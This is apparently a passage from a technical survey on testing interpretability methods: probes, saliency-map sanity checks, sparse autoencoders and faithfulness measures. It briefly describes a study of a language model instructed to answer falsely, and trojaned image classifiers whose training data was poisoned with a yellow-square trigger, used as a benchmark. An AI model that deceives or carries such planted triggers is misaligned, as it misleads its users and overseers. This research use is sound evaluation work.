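| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes could find where phrases began and ended, but BERT predicted words just as well without this information. This test was easy because BERT could see the words it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid those words, as in BERT's training, removing the information about phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points. They also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so the experiment shows only that the information matters little at the final step.

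*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) found that the original removal method also damages other information. In a repeat of the experiment on three properties, removing random directions hurt BERT more than removing the property for two of them. With more precise methods, which did less damage overall, removing the property hurt BERT more than removing random directions every time. The paper didn't repeat the test on phrase boundaries. But a method that removes too much should exaggerate a property's importance, so this flaw is unlikely to explain why removing phrase boundaries had so little effect.

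Newer experiments gave similar results. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right answer in 73.9% of the trials where the language model had given a wrong one. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in the language model Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer falsely. They split the model's activations into features and removed small groups of them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The difference between the shared and probe-only features was smaller when the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other: removing the shared features changed 12.2%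 of the answers, and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5%. Features that seem to matter only to the probe may therefore still have some influence on the model.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) both give the now-standard warning that an accurate probe does not show that a model uses the information. Researchers still infer use from accuracy. For example, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that identified true and false statements with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, and concludes that the model "is determining the truth of a statement" in its early to middle layers. The probe shows only that a classifier can recover the truth of such statements from those layers.

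Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims by the evidence they need. A probe can show an association, for example that a layer's activations predict whether the model refuses. Only an intervention, such as changing those activations, can show that they affect refusal. A claim about what would have happened on a particular prompt needs even stronger evidence.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 185 claims from 50 papers on model internals with the evidence for them. For 53.5% of the claims, the wording could suggest more than the method supported. The estimate is rough because language models did most of the classification, and the rate ranged from 34% to 66% when seven models repeated the classification. The rate also covers methods other than probes. Most of the gaps were smaller, typically where researchers had intervened on a model and then described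 the result as "the circuit" for a behaviour.

The result also depends on what "encodes" means. The study counted "the model encodes X" as the strongest kind of claim, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for other researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association, which a probe can support.

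## Testing whether an algorithm's output depends on the model

Researchers can detect an interpretation algorithm that ignores the model without knowing the correct interpretation. They run the algorithm $A$ on a model $f$ and on a drastically changed version $f'$, with the same input $x$ and settings $s$. If the change is large enough, $A(f', x, s)$ should differ from $A(f, x, s)$.

The gradient of a linear model passes this test. For $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ it is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the parameters changes the interpretation. With a deep network and a more elaborate algorithm, the formula rarely shows whether the output depends on the model, so an experiment is usually needed.

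### Random parameters and random labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two such tests for image classifiers. A saliency map is a heat map of important pixels.

The parameter test replaces a network's learned parameters with random numbers. It starts at the layer nearest the output and works back towards the input, with a new heat map at every stage. For Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet photographs, this took 17 steps. A second version randomises only one layer at a time and leaves the others unchanged.

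In the label test, a network was trained with the usual procedure, but on images whose labels had been shuffled, so that a handwritten 3 might be labelled "7". Training continued until the network had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Because shuffling had destroyed the relation between images and labels, the network could only guess on new images. If an algorithm produces the same heat maps for this network as for a properly trained one, the heat maps cannot explain anything about that relation.

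Both tests need a measure of similarity between heat maps. Adebayo and colleagues used rank correlation, both with and without the signs of the pixel values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and a measure based on the direction of edges. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient heat maps with random noise, and all four scores were within 0.002 of zero.

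The parameter test produced three kinds of result:

| Algorithm | How it makes a heat map | Effect of random parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivative of the class score for each pixel | Clear change |
| GradCAM | Weighted sum of activations in a late layer, with weights taken from the gradient | Clear change |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | Almost none |
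| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Almost none |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Gradient, or an average of gradients, multiplied by the pixel values | New signs, same outline |

In one example, a network estimated a child's age from an X-ray of the skeleton. Guided backpropagation gave virtually the same heat map for the trained network and for a network with completely random parameters. A radiologist who saw only one of the heat maps could not tell which network it came from.

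Adebayo and colleagues compare guided backpropagation to an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. The two outputs look very similar. Because the object in a photograph usually has clear edges, an edge detector's output can appear to show that a classifier is using the object.

A tiny network illustrates how edges can appear without any training. It slides one 3-by-3 filter with random weights over an image, applies a ReLU at each position, and adds up the results. Let $a_q$ be 1 if the ReLU at position $q$ is active and 0 otherwise, and let $w_{pq}$ be the weight that connects pixel $p$ to that position. The gradient for pixel $p$ is then

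$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{q \in N(p)} a_q\,w_{pq}$$

where $N(p)$ is the block of nine positions around the pixel. The gradient depends only on which of these nine ReLUs are active. In a uniform area such as a clear sky the pattern is the same everywhere, so every pixel gets the same value. At an edge the pattern changes, and the edge shows up in the heat map.

Integrated gradients and gradient × input have a different problem, which is that the input can shape their heat maps even when the network is random. Take four pixels with values $(0, 0, 1, 1)$, and suppose that the gradient is $(0.9, -0.4, 0.5, -0.6)$ for a trained network and $(-0.2, 0.7, -0.8, 0.3)$ for a random one. Multiplying each gradient by the pixel values gives $(0, 0, 0.5, -0.6)$ and $(0, 0, -0.8, 0.3)$. Both heat maps are blank on the black pixels and strong on the white ones. Their rank correlation is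 0.78 if the signs are ignored and −1 if they are kept. In a full-sized photograph, agreements and disagreements in sign tend to cancel out. Adebayo and colleagues found that the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, but the outline of a bird remained visible through many more steps.

Whether integrated gradients passes the test therefore depends on how its values are displayed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, two of the algorithm's inventors, in which the algorithm passes when the comparison keeps the sign of each value. That is a fair defence of the algorithm, but many people look at heat maps that show only the size of each value.

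### The objection that the task causes the similarity

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that nobody should explain a model with an algorithm whose output doesn't depend on it, but they deny that the experiments showed guided backpropagation to be such an algorithm.

Yona and Greenfeld's simplest example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on plain backgrounds. A network that recognizes digits should use the strokes, so a correct heat map highlights them. A random network may also respond to the strokes, because the image contains nothing else. The two heat maps could be similar even if the algorithm's output depended completely on the model. Yona and Greenfeld suspect the same problem in ImageNet, where many photographs show one object in the middle of the frame.

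They express this as a causal graph with four variables. $T$ is the task, meaning a set of images with their labels. $X$ is the test image, $M$ records whether the network is trained or random, and $S$ is the heat map:

$$M \leftarrow T \rightarrow X \rightarrow S, \qquad M \rightarrow S$$

The task affects the model because the network trains on it. It also affects the image, because researchers usually take test images from the same collection. The test is supposed to measure the arrow from $M$ to $S$, but $M$ and $S$ also have a connection through $T$ and $X$, known as a back-door path. The standard remedy is to make the comparison separately for each task $t$ and then average:

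$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is a random one. The original test is the special case that includes only natural tasks, such as reading digits.

Yona and Greenfeld then add an artificial task. They delete the bottom half of a digit with probability ½ and train a network to detect whether anything is missing. Suppose the two tasks are equally likely and the test image is a complete digit. The normal task always produces complete digits and the artificial one produces them half the time, so the weights in the formula are ⅔ for the normal task and ⅓ for the artificial one. For guided backpropagation, the difference between the trained and random networks is close to zero on the normal task but large on the artificial one. The weighted average is therefore not zero, so guided backpropagation passes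 the test.

In another experiment, they put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon. The correct label always came from a group of five classes that included espresso, so the network had to learn to ignore the baboon. It was about 77% accurate. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted only the espresso for this network, but highlighted both pictures for a random one. Both algorithms also passed the test when the researchers added a rectangle or a circle to a digit and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape.

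The causal argument is weaker than it appears, because running both networks on the same image already blocks the path through $X$. The original test therefore did measure an effect of the model on the heat map. That effect was close to zero on the tasks Adebayo and colleagues used but is larger on others. The formula averages over tasks with different effects, so its result depends on the choice of tasks.

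The experiments still refute the claim that guided backpropagation always ignores the model, although the published evidence is mainly example pictures. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* attributes the failures to the network's built-in tendencies, which are strong enough to produce plausible heat maps for some combinations of algorithm and task. This doesn't help the radiologist, because the two X-ray heat maps look the same even if the algorithm works well on images of espressos.

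Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the test may be too weak to be very useful. If the gradient and guided backpropagation both pass, the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

### Noise, leftovers and attempts at repair

Binder and colleagues noticed that guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation do badly in the parameter test but beat the gradient and integrated gradients in another test, in which researchers blur the pixels that each heat map ranks highest and measure how the model's score changes. Several of Binder's team invented layer-wise relevance propagation, so they had a stake in the outcome, but their arguments don't depend on it.

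They show that SSIM rewards noise. For two patches, one factor in the SSIM formula is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, $\sigma_{AB}$ is zero and the whole factor is small. A tool that printed fresh random noise every time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, so the gradient's good result may owe something to this.

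Randomising from the output backwards also leaves part of the trained network in place. The network can be written as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the early layers that are still intact and $g$ is the randomised ones. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to the surface of a lake, no choice of $g$ can make the network respond to it, and an accurate heat map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Strong activations in $\phi$ also tend to stay influential. If one group of activations is ten times as strong as another group of the same size, new random weights give the weaker group the larger contribution in absolute value only about 6% of the time.

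Some networks have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer in such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores. An accurate heat map should therefore also remain similar, so an algorithm could improve its test result only by becoming less accurate. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether a heat map changes at all, but should not be used to rank algorithms that pass.

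*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two fixes. The "smooth" test makes heat maps for 50 slightly noisy copies of an image and averages them before comparing the two networks, which removes much of the noise in the maps. It also starts randomising at the input, so trained early layers can't pass on their features. Gradient-based algorithms did worse on this test than on the original.

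The "efficient" test randomises the whole network at once and doesn't compare the heat maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the values in each heat map into bins and computes the entropy $\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of values in bin $i$. The score is the relative increase in entropy from the original heat map $e$ to the heat map $\hat{e}$ of the random network:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

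If the values fill two bins equally before and four bins equally after, the entropy doubles and $q = 1$. The reasoning is that a disordered network should have a disordered heat map. But this entropy doesn't depend on where the values are. If the bright area moved from one corner to the opposite one, $q$ would be zero even though the heat map had changed completely.

The efficient test ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient, the reverse of the 2018 order. It also ranked random numbers lower than the original test did, though not always lowest. Hedström and colleagues rated the reliability of the tests from 0 to 1. In each of 16 comparisons, at least one repaired test scored higher than the original, sometimes by a very small margin, and no test scored above 0.74. The outputs of all ten algorithms they examined, including guided backpropagation, changed to some degree when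 the network was random, so all ten pass if any change is enough.

### Sparse autoencoders

The same question arises for tools that interpret a language model's activations instead of its input. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, with each concept a direction in activation space and only a few active at once.

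A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to find these directions. For a vector of activations $h$, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $z$ is many times longer than $h$. Each entry $z_j$ measures how active one feature is, and column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Training minimises

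$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j |z_j|$$

so the autoencoder has to reconstruct $h$ accurately while keeping most of $z$ at zero. Some versions drop the penalty and simply keep the $k$ largest entries.

The features are unnamed, and there may be tens of thousands of them, so researchers use a language model to describe them. The model is given passages in which a feature is most active and writes a short description, such as "words related to economic development". A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active. In a version called fuzzing, it is given passages with some words marked and predicts whether the feature is active on those words. The automated interpretability score measures how accurate these predictions are, often as an AUC, for which guessing would give 0.5. The autoencoder and the describing model together make up the interpretation algorithm,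 and a feature with its description is the interpretation.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their autoencoders had 64 times as many features as $h$ has entries and kept 32 active at a time. The researchers scored 100 random features from each autoencoder. They compared the trained model with four alternatives:

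- the model as it was before any training;
- a model whose parameters were all random, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones in each matrix;
- the same kind of random model with the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token;
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector in place of the embedding every time a token appeared.

In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. The random versions did relatively badly in the smallest model, but the gap between them and the trained version narrowed as the models grew.

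The control shows that the score can detect nonsense. But the control model had all its trained parameters and still scored far worse than untrained models, so the score seems to depend less on training than on whether the same word gets the same vector each time.

The features themselves suggest why. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature was active on the word "papers", whether the text was about abrasive papers, vehicle papers or essays. A description that mentions the word "papers" is enough to predict such a feature almost perfectly. To measure this, Heap and colleagues used the entropy of each feature over tokens,

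$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token $t$ in its top passages. A feature that responds only to "papers" has $H = 0$, and one that responds equally to four words has $H = \log 4$.

This measure did separate the models. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained model, as expected if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In the random models it was mostly lower and didn't rise in this way. High entropy alone is not a good sign, because the control had the highest entropy. The trained model stood out because some of its features had both high entropy and a high interpretability score, meaning they responded to many words and still fitted their descriptions.

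Heap and colleagues also point out that the autoencoder may be describing the random network faithfully. Suppose the activations are a mixture of a few features, $h = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the features' directions and $z$ contains their coefficients. A layer with random weights $W$ turns this into $Wh = (WD)z$. The directions change but the coefficients don't, so the layer's output still contains the information about which word is present. The interpretation "this direction is active on the word 'papers'" can therefore be true of an untrained network.

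This result differs from guided backpropagation's failure on the X-ray because Heap and colleagues compared scores, not the features themselves, and each autoencoder learned its features from its own network's activations. The experiment shows that a high average score is poor evidence that a feature comes from training, but not that sparse autoencoders ignore the model. The researchers draw the same conclusion and add that they tested only one family of models.

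*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the feature directions start at random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. The descriptions of these features had an average accuracy of 0.88, against 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. This is weaker evidence against autoencoders than it seems, because the directions can still learn a good deal. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to a useful direction at right angles to that starting point. When the directions were fixed, one type of autoencoder explained only 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% after normal training.

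Their results on artificial data are more worrying. They built activations from 3,200 known features and trained four types of autoencoder on those activations. When some features were much more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7% to 9% of the features.

### Choosing what to compare with

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time linked parts of its brain to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research needs protection against similar results. It proposes also running the whole analysis on random networks and counting how often they produce a result at least as strong as the trained network's. With $B$ random networks, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$,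 so 20 are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

This is a stricter standard than comparison with chance. Heap and colleagues' random models scored well above the chance level of 0.5, so a researcher who made only that comparison would have judged their features successful.

Besides randomising all the parameters, researchers can randomise a single block, rotate the activations, or use a partly trained copy of the network. Each comparison tests a different claim. For instance, to find out whether a feature was already present in the word embeddings, they can keep the embeddings and randomise everything else. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing such tests a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may fit the trained network equally well.

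### What a pass or a failure permits

When guided backpropagation fails on the X-ray network, its heat maps are useless for debugging that network, because they would look the same if the network had learned nothing. The failure doesn't prove that the method would fail on every network and task, or that a particular heat map is wrong. The trained network may use the outlines that the heat map shows, but the heat map is no evidence that it does.

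Passing the test establishes even less, because a tool can pass while producing meaningless heat maps. For example, a tool could add up all of a network's parameters, use the total to seed a random-number generator, and colour the pixels with the generator's output. Almost any change to the model would completely change the tool's heat maps, so it would do extremely well in the original test. To find out whether a heat map is accurate, researchers need other measurements, such as the effect of altering the pixels it ranks highly.

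Neither result measures the model's interpretability, though either is easily misread that way. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a smoothed version of each to three networks that locate objects in photographs. They inspected the heat maps by eye and scored, out of 7, how much the maps changed when the parameters were random. All four algorithms scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0. On an older network, Faster R-CNN, integrated gradients scored 5 and guided backpropagation scored 1.

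Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that EfficientDet-D0 is the most interpretable of the three networks, but their scores show only that its heat maps are more sensitive to its parameters. They attribute guided backpropagation's result to the network's lack of ReLUs, the only place where the algorithm differs from the plain gradient. On this network, guided backpropagation is therefore the same as the gradient. This explains why it passes the test, but it doesn't make the network easier for a person to understand.

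## Measuring whether an interpretation is true of the model

An interpretation can pass a randomisation test and still be false, so researchers also need to measure its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it describes the model. They can easily end up measuring its plausibility instead, which is how convincing it looks to people.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, want researchers to evaluate plausibility and faithfulness separately and to state which one they are evaluating. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful interpretation, may base a legal decision on reasoning that the model never used.

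### Why approval is not evidence

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no test of faithfulness should use human opinions of an interpretation. Someone who could tell whether an interpretation was accurate would already understand the model and wouldn't need the interpretation. Human labels of the correct evidence can help in comparing models, but they are also unsuitable for testing faithfulness because they show what evidence a model should use. When the model has made a mistake, a faithful interpretation may have to differ from those labels.

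False interpretations can help people do a task better, so measuring how well people do with interpretations doesn't establish that the interpretations are true, even though it looks more objective. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a text classifier with heat maps over the words. When the classifier is right, the heat map highlights random content words, and when it is wrong, random punctuation marks. Users find the content words more convincing, so they trust the classifier more when it is right and make better decisions, although every heat map is false. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats this kind of help as a separate property, utility.

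### One interpretation or a whole algorithm

Most measures of faithfulness score one interpretation of one output. Judging an interpretation algorithm requires testing it on many models and inputs, because even an algorithm that always highlights the largest object describes some classifiers correctly.

Results can also change with the kind of input. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a sparse autoencoder feature that seemed to control whether a language model refused requests. Researchers had found the feature using chat-formatted text, and it failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

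Jacovi and Goldberg think a perfectly faithful algorithm will probably never exist. They argue that an interpretation is an approximation that loses information, so it must deviate from the model's reasoning on some inputs. That doesn't follow, because a statement can be incomplete without being false, as the gradient of the lender's formula was. But they are right that researchers should ask how faithful an algorithm is for particular models, tasks and inputs, since it might be accurate enough for film reviews and not for question answering.

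### Deleting what the interpretation names

The commonest tests change the input and watch the output. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the answer it gave, such as a probability, and let $R$ be the set of features that an interpretation names. Write $x^R$ for the input with only those features kept and $x^{\setminus R}$ for the input with them deleted. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define two measures:

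$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because it means the identified features support the answer almost as well as the whole input does. High comprehensiveness is also good, because the model loses confidence when those features are removed.

Suppose a model scores how likely a film review is to be positive. Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be 1 if the review contains "superb", "brilliant" and "moving", and 0 if it doesn't:

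$$s(x) = 0.1 + 0.5\max(x_1, x_2) + 0.3\,x_3$$

A review with all three words scores 0.9. Which single word best explains the score?

| Word named | Score with only that word | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without that word | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| "moving" | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Sufficiency ranks "superb" above "moving", and comprehensiveness does the reverse. All the numbers are exact. "Superb" has a larger effect than "moving" by itself, but deleting it has little or no effect when "brilliant" remains in the input. Jacovi and Goldberg note that deletion tests assume each part of the input contributes independently, and the maximum in this formula breaks that assumption.

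Naming both "superb" and "brilliant" gives a sufficiency of 0.3 and a comprehensiveness of 0.5, which is at least as good as naming either word alone on both measures. But longer lists tend to score better, and a list of every word has a perfect sufficiency of 0, so lists should be compared at the same length. DeYoung and colleagues average the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

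Infidelity applies to feature attributions. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write it as

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the attribution and $I$ is a random change that someone subtracts from the input. The attribution predicts that the score will fall by $\phi^\top I$, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction. (Li and colleagues print the formula with the square on the change in score alone, so a perfect prediction would not generally get 0.)

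An attribution's infidelity depends on which changes someone tries. Two possible attributions for the film review are $(0, 0, 0.3)$ and $(0.25, 0.25, 0.3)$, the second of which is the Shapley value. If $I$ deletes one word at random, the score falls by 0, 0 or 0.3, so $(0, 0, 0.3)$ has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley value about 0.04. If $I$ deletes all three words, the score falls by 0.8, so the Shapley value has an infidelity of 0 and the other attribution 0.25. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) shows that many existing algorithms each minimise infidelity for some choice of changes, so an algorithm may do well only because the test used the changes that favour it.

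Li and colleagues also list sensitivity, the largest change in an interpretation when the input changes slightly. Lower sensitivity is considered better, even though a tool that prints the same heat map for every input has the lowest sensitivity possible.

DeYoung and colleagues applied their measures to seven collections of text in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. These are the results for film reviews, all from the same network:

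| Source of the word scores | Agreement with human-marked words (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random numbers | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agrees best with people, while LIME does best on both deletion measures, although its lead in sufficiency is tiny. The same method can lead in both plausibility and faithfulness. On a collection of sentence pairs, LIME came first on all three measures. The deletion measures also favor LIME, because it chooses its weights by deleting words and observing the output.

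### Unnatural inputs and retraining

A photograph with most of its pixels greyed out is unlike anything in a network's training data. If the network's score falls, the cause may be the loss of important evidence or just the damage to the image.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018), a network classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour cut its accuracy to 0.5%, but a new network trained on pictures altered in this way reached 63.53%. The altered pictures therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, though the original network couldn't use it.

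They therefore propose a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Run the interpretation algorithm on every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the pixels that it ranks highest with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The algorithm scores better when accuracy falls further. To check the test, Hooker and colleagues made artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and deleted the useless features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which would have given this terrible ranking a good score, but with retraining it held up until they began deleting the informative features.

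On three large collections of photographs, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that combine gradients from 15 noisy copies of the image, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did far better.

Li and colleagues object to retraining because it takes an enormous amount of computation and because they think it does more to explain how a type of network learns from its data than to explain one trained model. *GANMEX* (2020) likewise describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the dataset's key features.

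The objection seems right. Suppose a network recognises horses only by a copyright tag, and a faithful heat map marks that tag. If someone deletes the tags and retrains, the new network can learn the shape of a horse instead. Accuracy then hardly falls, so the faithful heat map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is a different one, but reply that if accuracy does fall, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. That is plausible, but it doesn't apply to the horse example, where accuracy hardly falls.

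Even a large fall in accuracy can mislead. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) blurred heat maps before running ROAR. Blurring uses only the heat map, so it cannot add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. A filter that spreads out the brightest values improved it in 74.

The likely reason is the shape of the holes. Song and colleagues deleted half of each image in a set of bird photographs without using any model. A retrained network was still 71% accurate when they deleted scattered pixels, but 28% accurate when they deleted a single random rectangle. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so compact holes destroy more of it, and blurred heat maps produce more compact holes. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the retrained network can also use the positions of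 the missing pixels as clues.

### Planting the answer in advance

Researchers can avoid deletion and retraining if they build a model whose important features they already know. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) does this with a framework called BAM. Yang and Kim pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into each of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They then trained two networks on the same 100,000 pictures, one to name the object and the other to name the scene.

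Removing the objects cut the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about the level of guessing, while the scene network's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. A dog therefore matters much more to the object network, and a faithful heat map should show this. If $G(f)$ is the average attribution of the object's pixels for network $f$, the test is the difference

$$G(f_{\text{object}}) - G(f_{\text{scene}})$$

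A large difference between the numbers for the two networks is good. Comparing the networks also catches a useless tool that gives every pixel a zero, which would look excellent if the test only checked that the tool gave dogs low numbers for the scene network.

Another BAM measure, which needs only the scene network, is how often the pixels of a pasted dog get a lower attribution than the piece of scene they cover. Yang and Kim found that the ranking of algorithms depended on the measure. Their measures detect only one kind of error, which is giving importance to something unimportant.

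Li and colleagues describe a similar test with trojaned models. Someone adds a small mark, such as a yellow square in the corner, to some of the training images and gives every marked image the same label. The network learns to give that label whenever the mark is present. A faithful heat map should then highlight the mark rather than the object in the image.

These tests avoid Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human labels, because the researchers know what they built into the model and don't have to guess what it should use. But a yellow square is unusually easy to find. An algorithm that finds it may still do badly on a model that relies on many features, or on one where words like "superb" and "brilliant" can substitute for each other.

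### The choices inside a measure

Shanklin and colleagues ask why measures of faithfulness give such different results. In one example, three attributions explain the same output of a model with four features. One scores best on infidelity, another on sufficiency and the third on comprehensiveness.

They break a measure into three choices. The comparisons, $\nu$, are the other inputs on which someone runs the model. The assessment, $\ell$, is what counts in the interpretation's favour at each comparison. The aggregation, $\mathcal{A}$, combines the assessments into one number. The faithfulness of an interpretation $e$ is then

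$$\mathrm{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big]$$

where $\omega$ is one comparison. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks interpretations. Five of the eight show the range:

| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | The attribution predicts the change in score | Mean |
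| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features, replaced with baseline values | Larger attributions go with larger falls in score | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The named features deleted | The score falls | One comparison |
| Sufficiency | Only the named features kept | The score stays high | One comparison |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Random changes to the lower-ranked features | The score hardly moves | Mean |

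From this they conclude that faithfulness is a common but "incompletely specified" relation between a model and an explanation. Explanations are always judged against the model's behaviour, but a list of words can be read as different claims about that behaviour. Listing "superb" might mean that the model can't reach its score without the word, which is false in the film review, or that the word alone produces much of the score, which is true.

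If the eight measures were imperfect ways of measuring the same quantity, more accurate measurement would make their results agree. It can't do that for the film review, where there is no measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues also reject the idea that the measures are based on rival concepts of faithfulness, since all eight check a claim against the model's scores on different inputs.

That agreement arises partly because the framework admits only measures of this kind. It excludes ROAR, which changes the model, and would also exclude a requirement that an interpretation match the model's internal computation. People who want that requirement may well have a different concept of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to feature attributions and lists of features, where it is convincing.

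### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues' case study is the notice that a US lender must send after refusing someone credit. The requirement comes from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Regulation B implements. The notice must give the "principal reasons" for the refusal. The law requires these reasons to be faithful, since under the official interpretation, which they quote, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

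However, while a lender may not omit a principal reason, the law doesn't require it to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or to use a particular method of choosing the reasons. One method given as an official example is to compare the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. In 2022 the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, clarified that the duty to give reasons applies fully to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the statute and the official interpretation still apply.

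Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for writing these notices, and the bank later filed a patent application for it:

1. Group related inputs into factors that a notice can name, such as credit history.
2. Choose the profile of an approved applicant as a reference.
3. Use the Shapley value to divide the difference between the two scores among the factors.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

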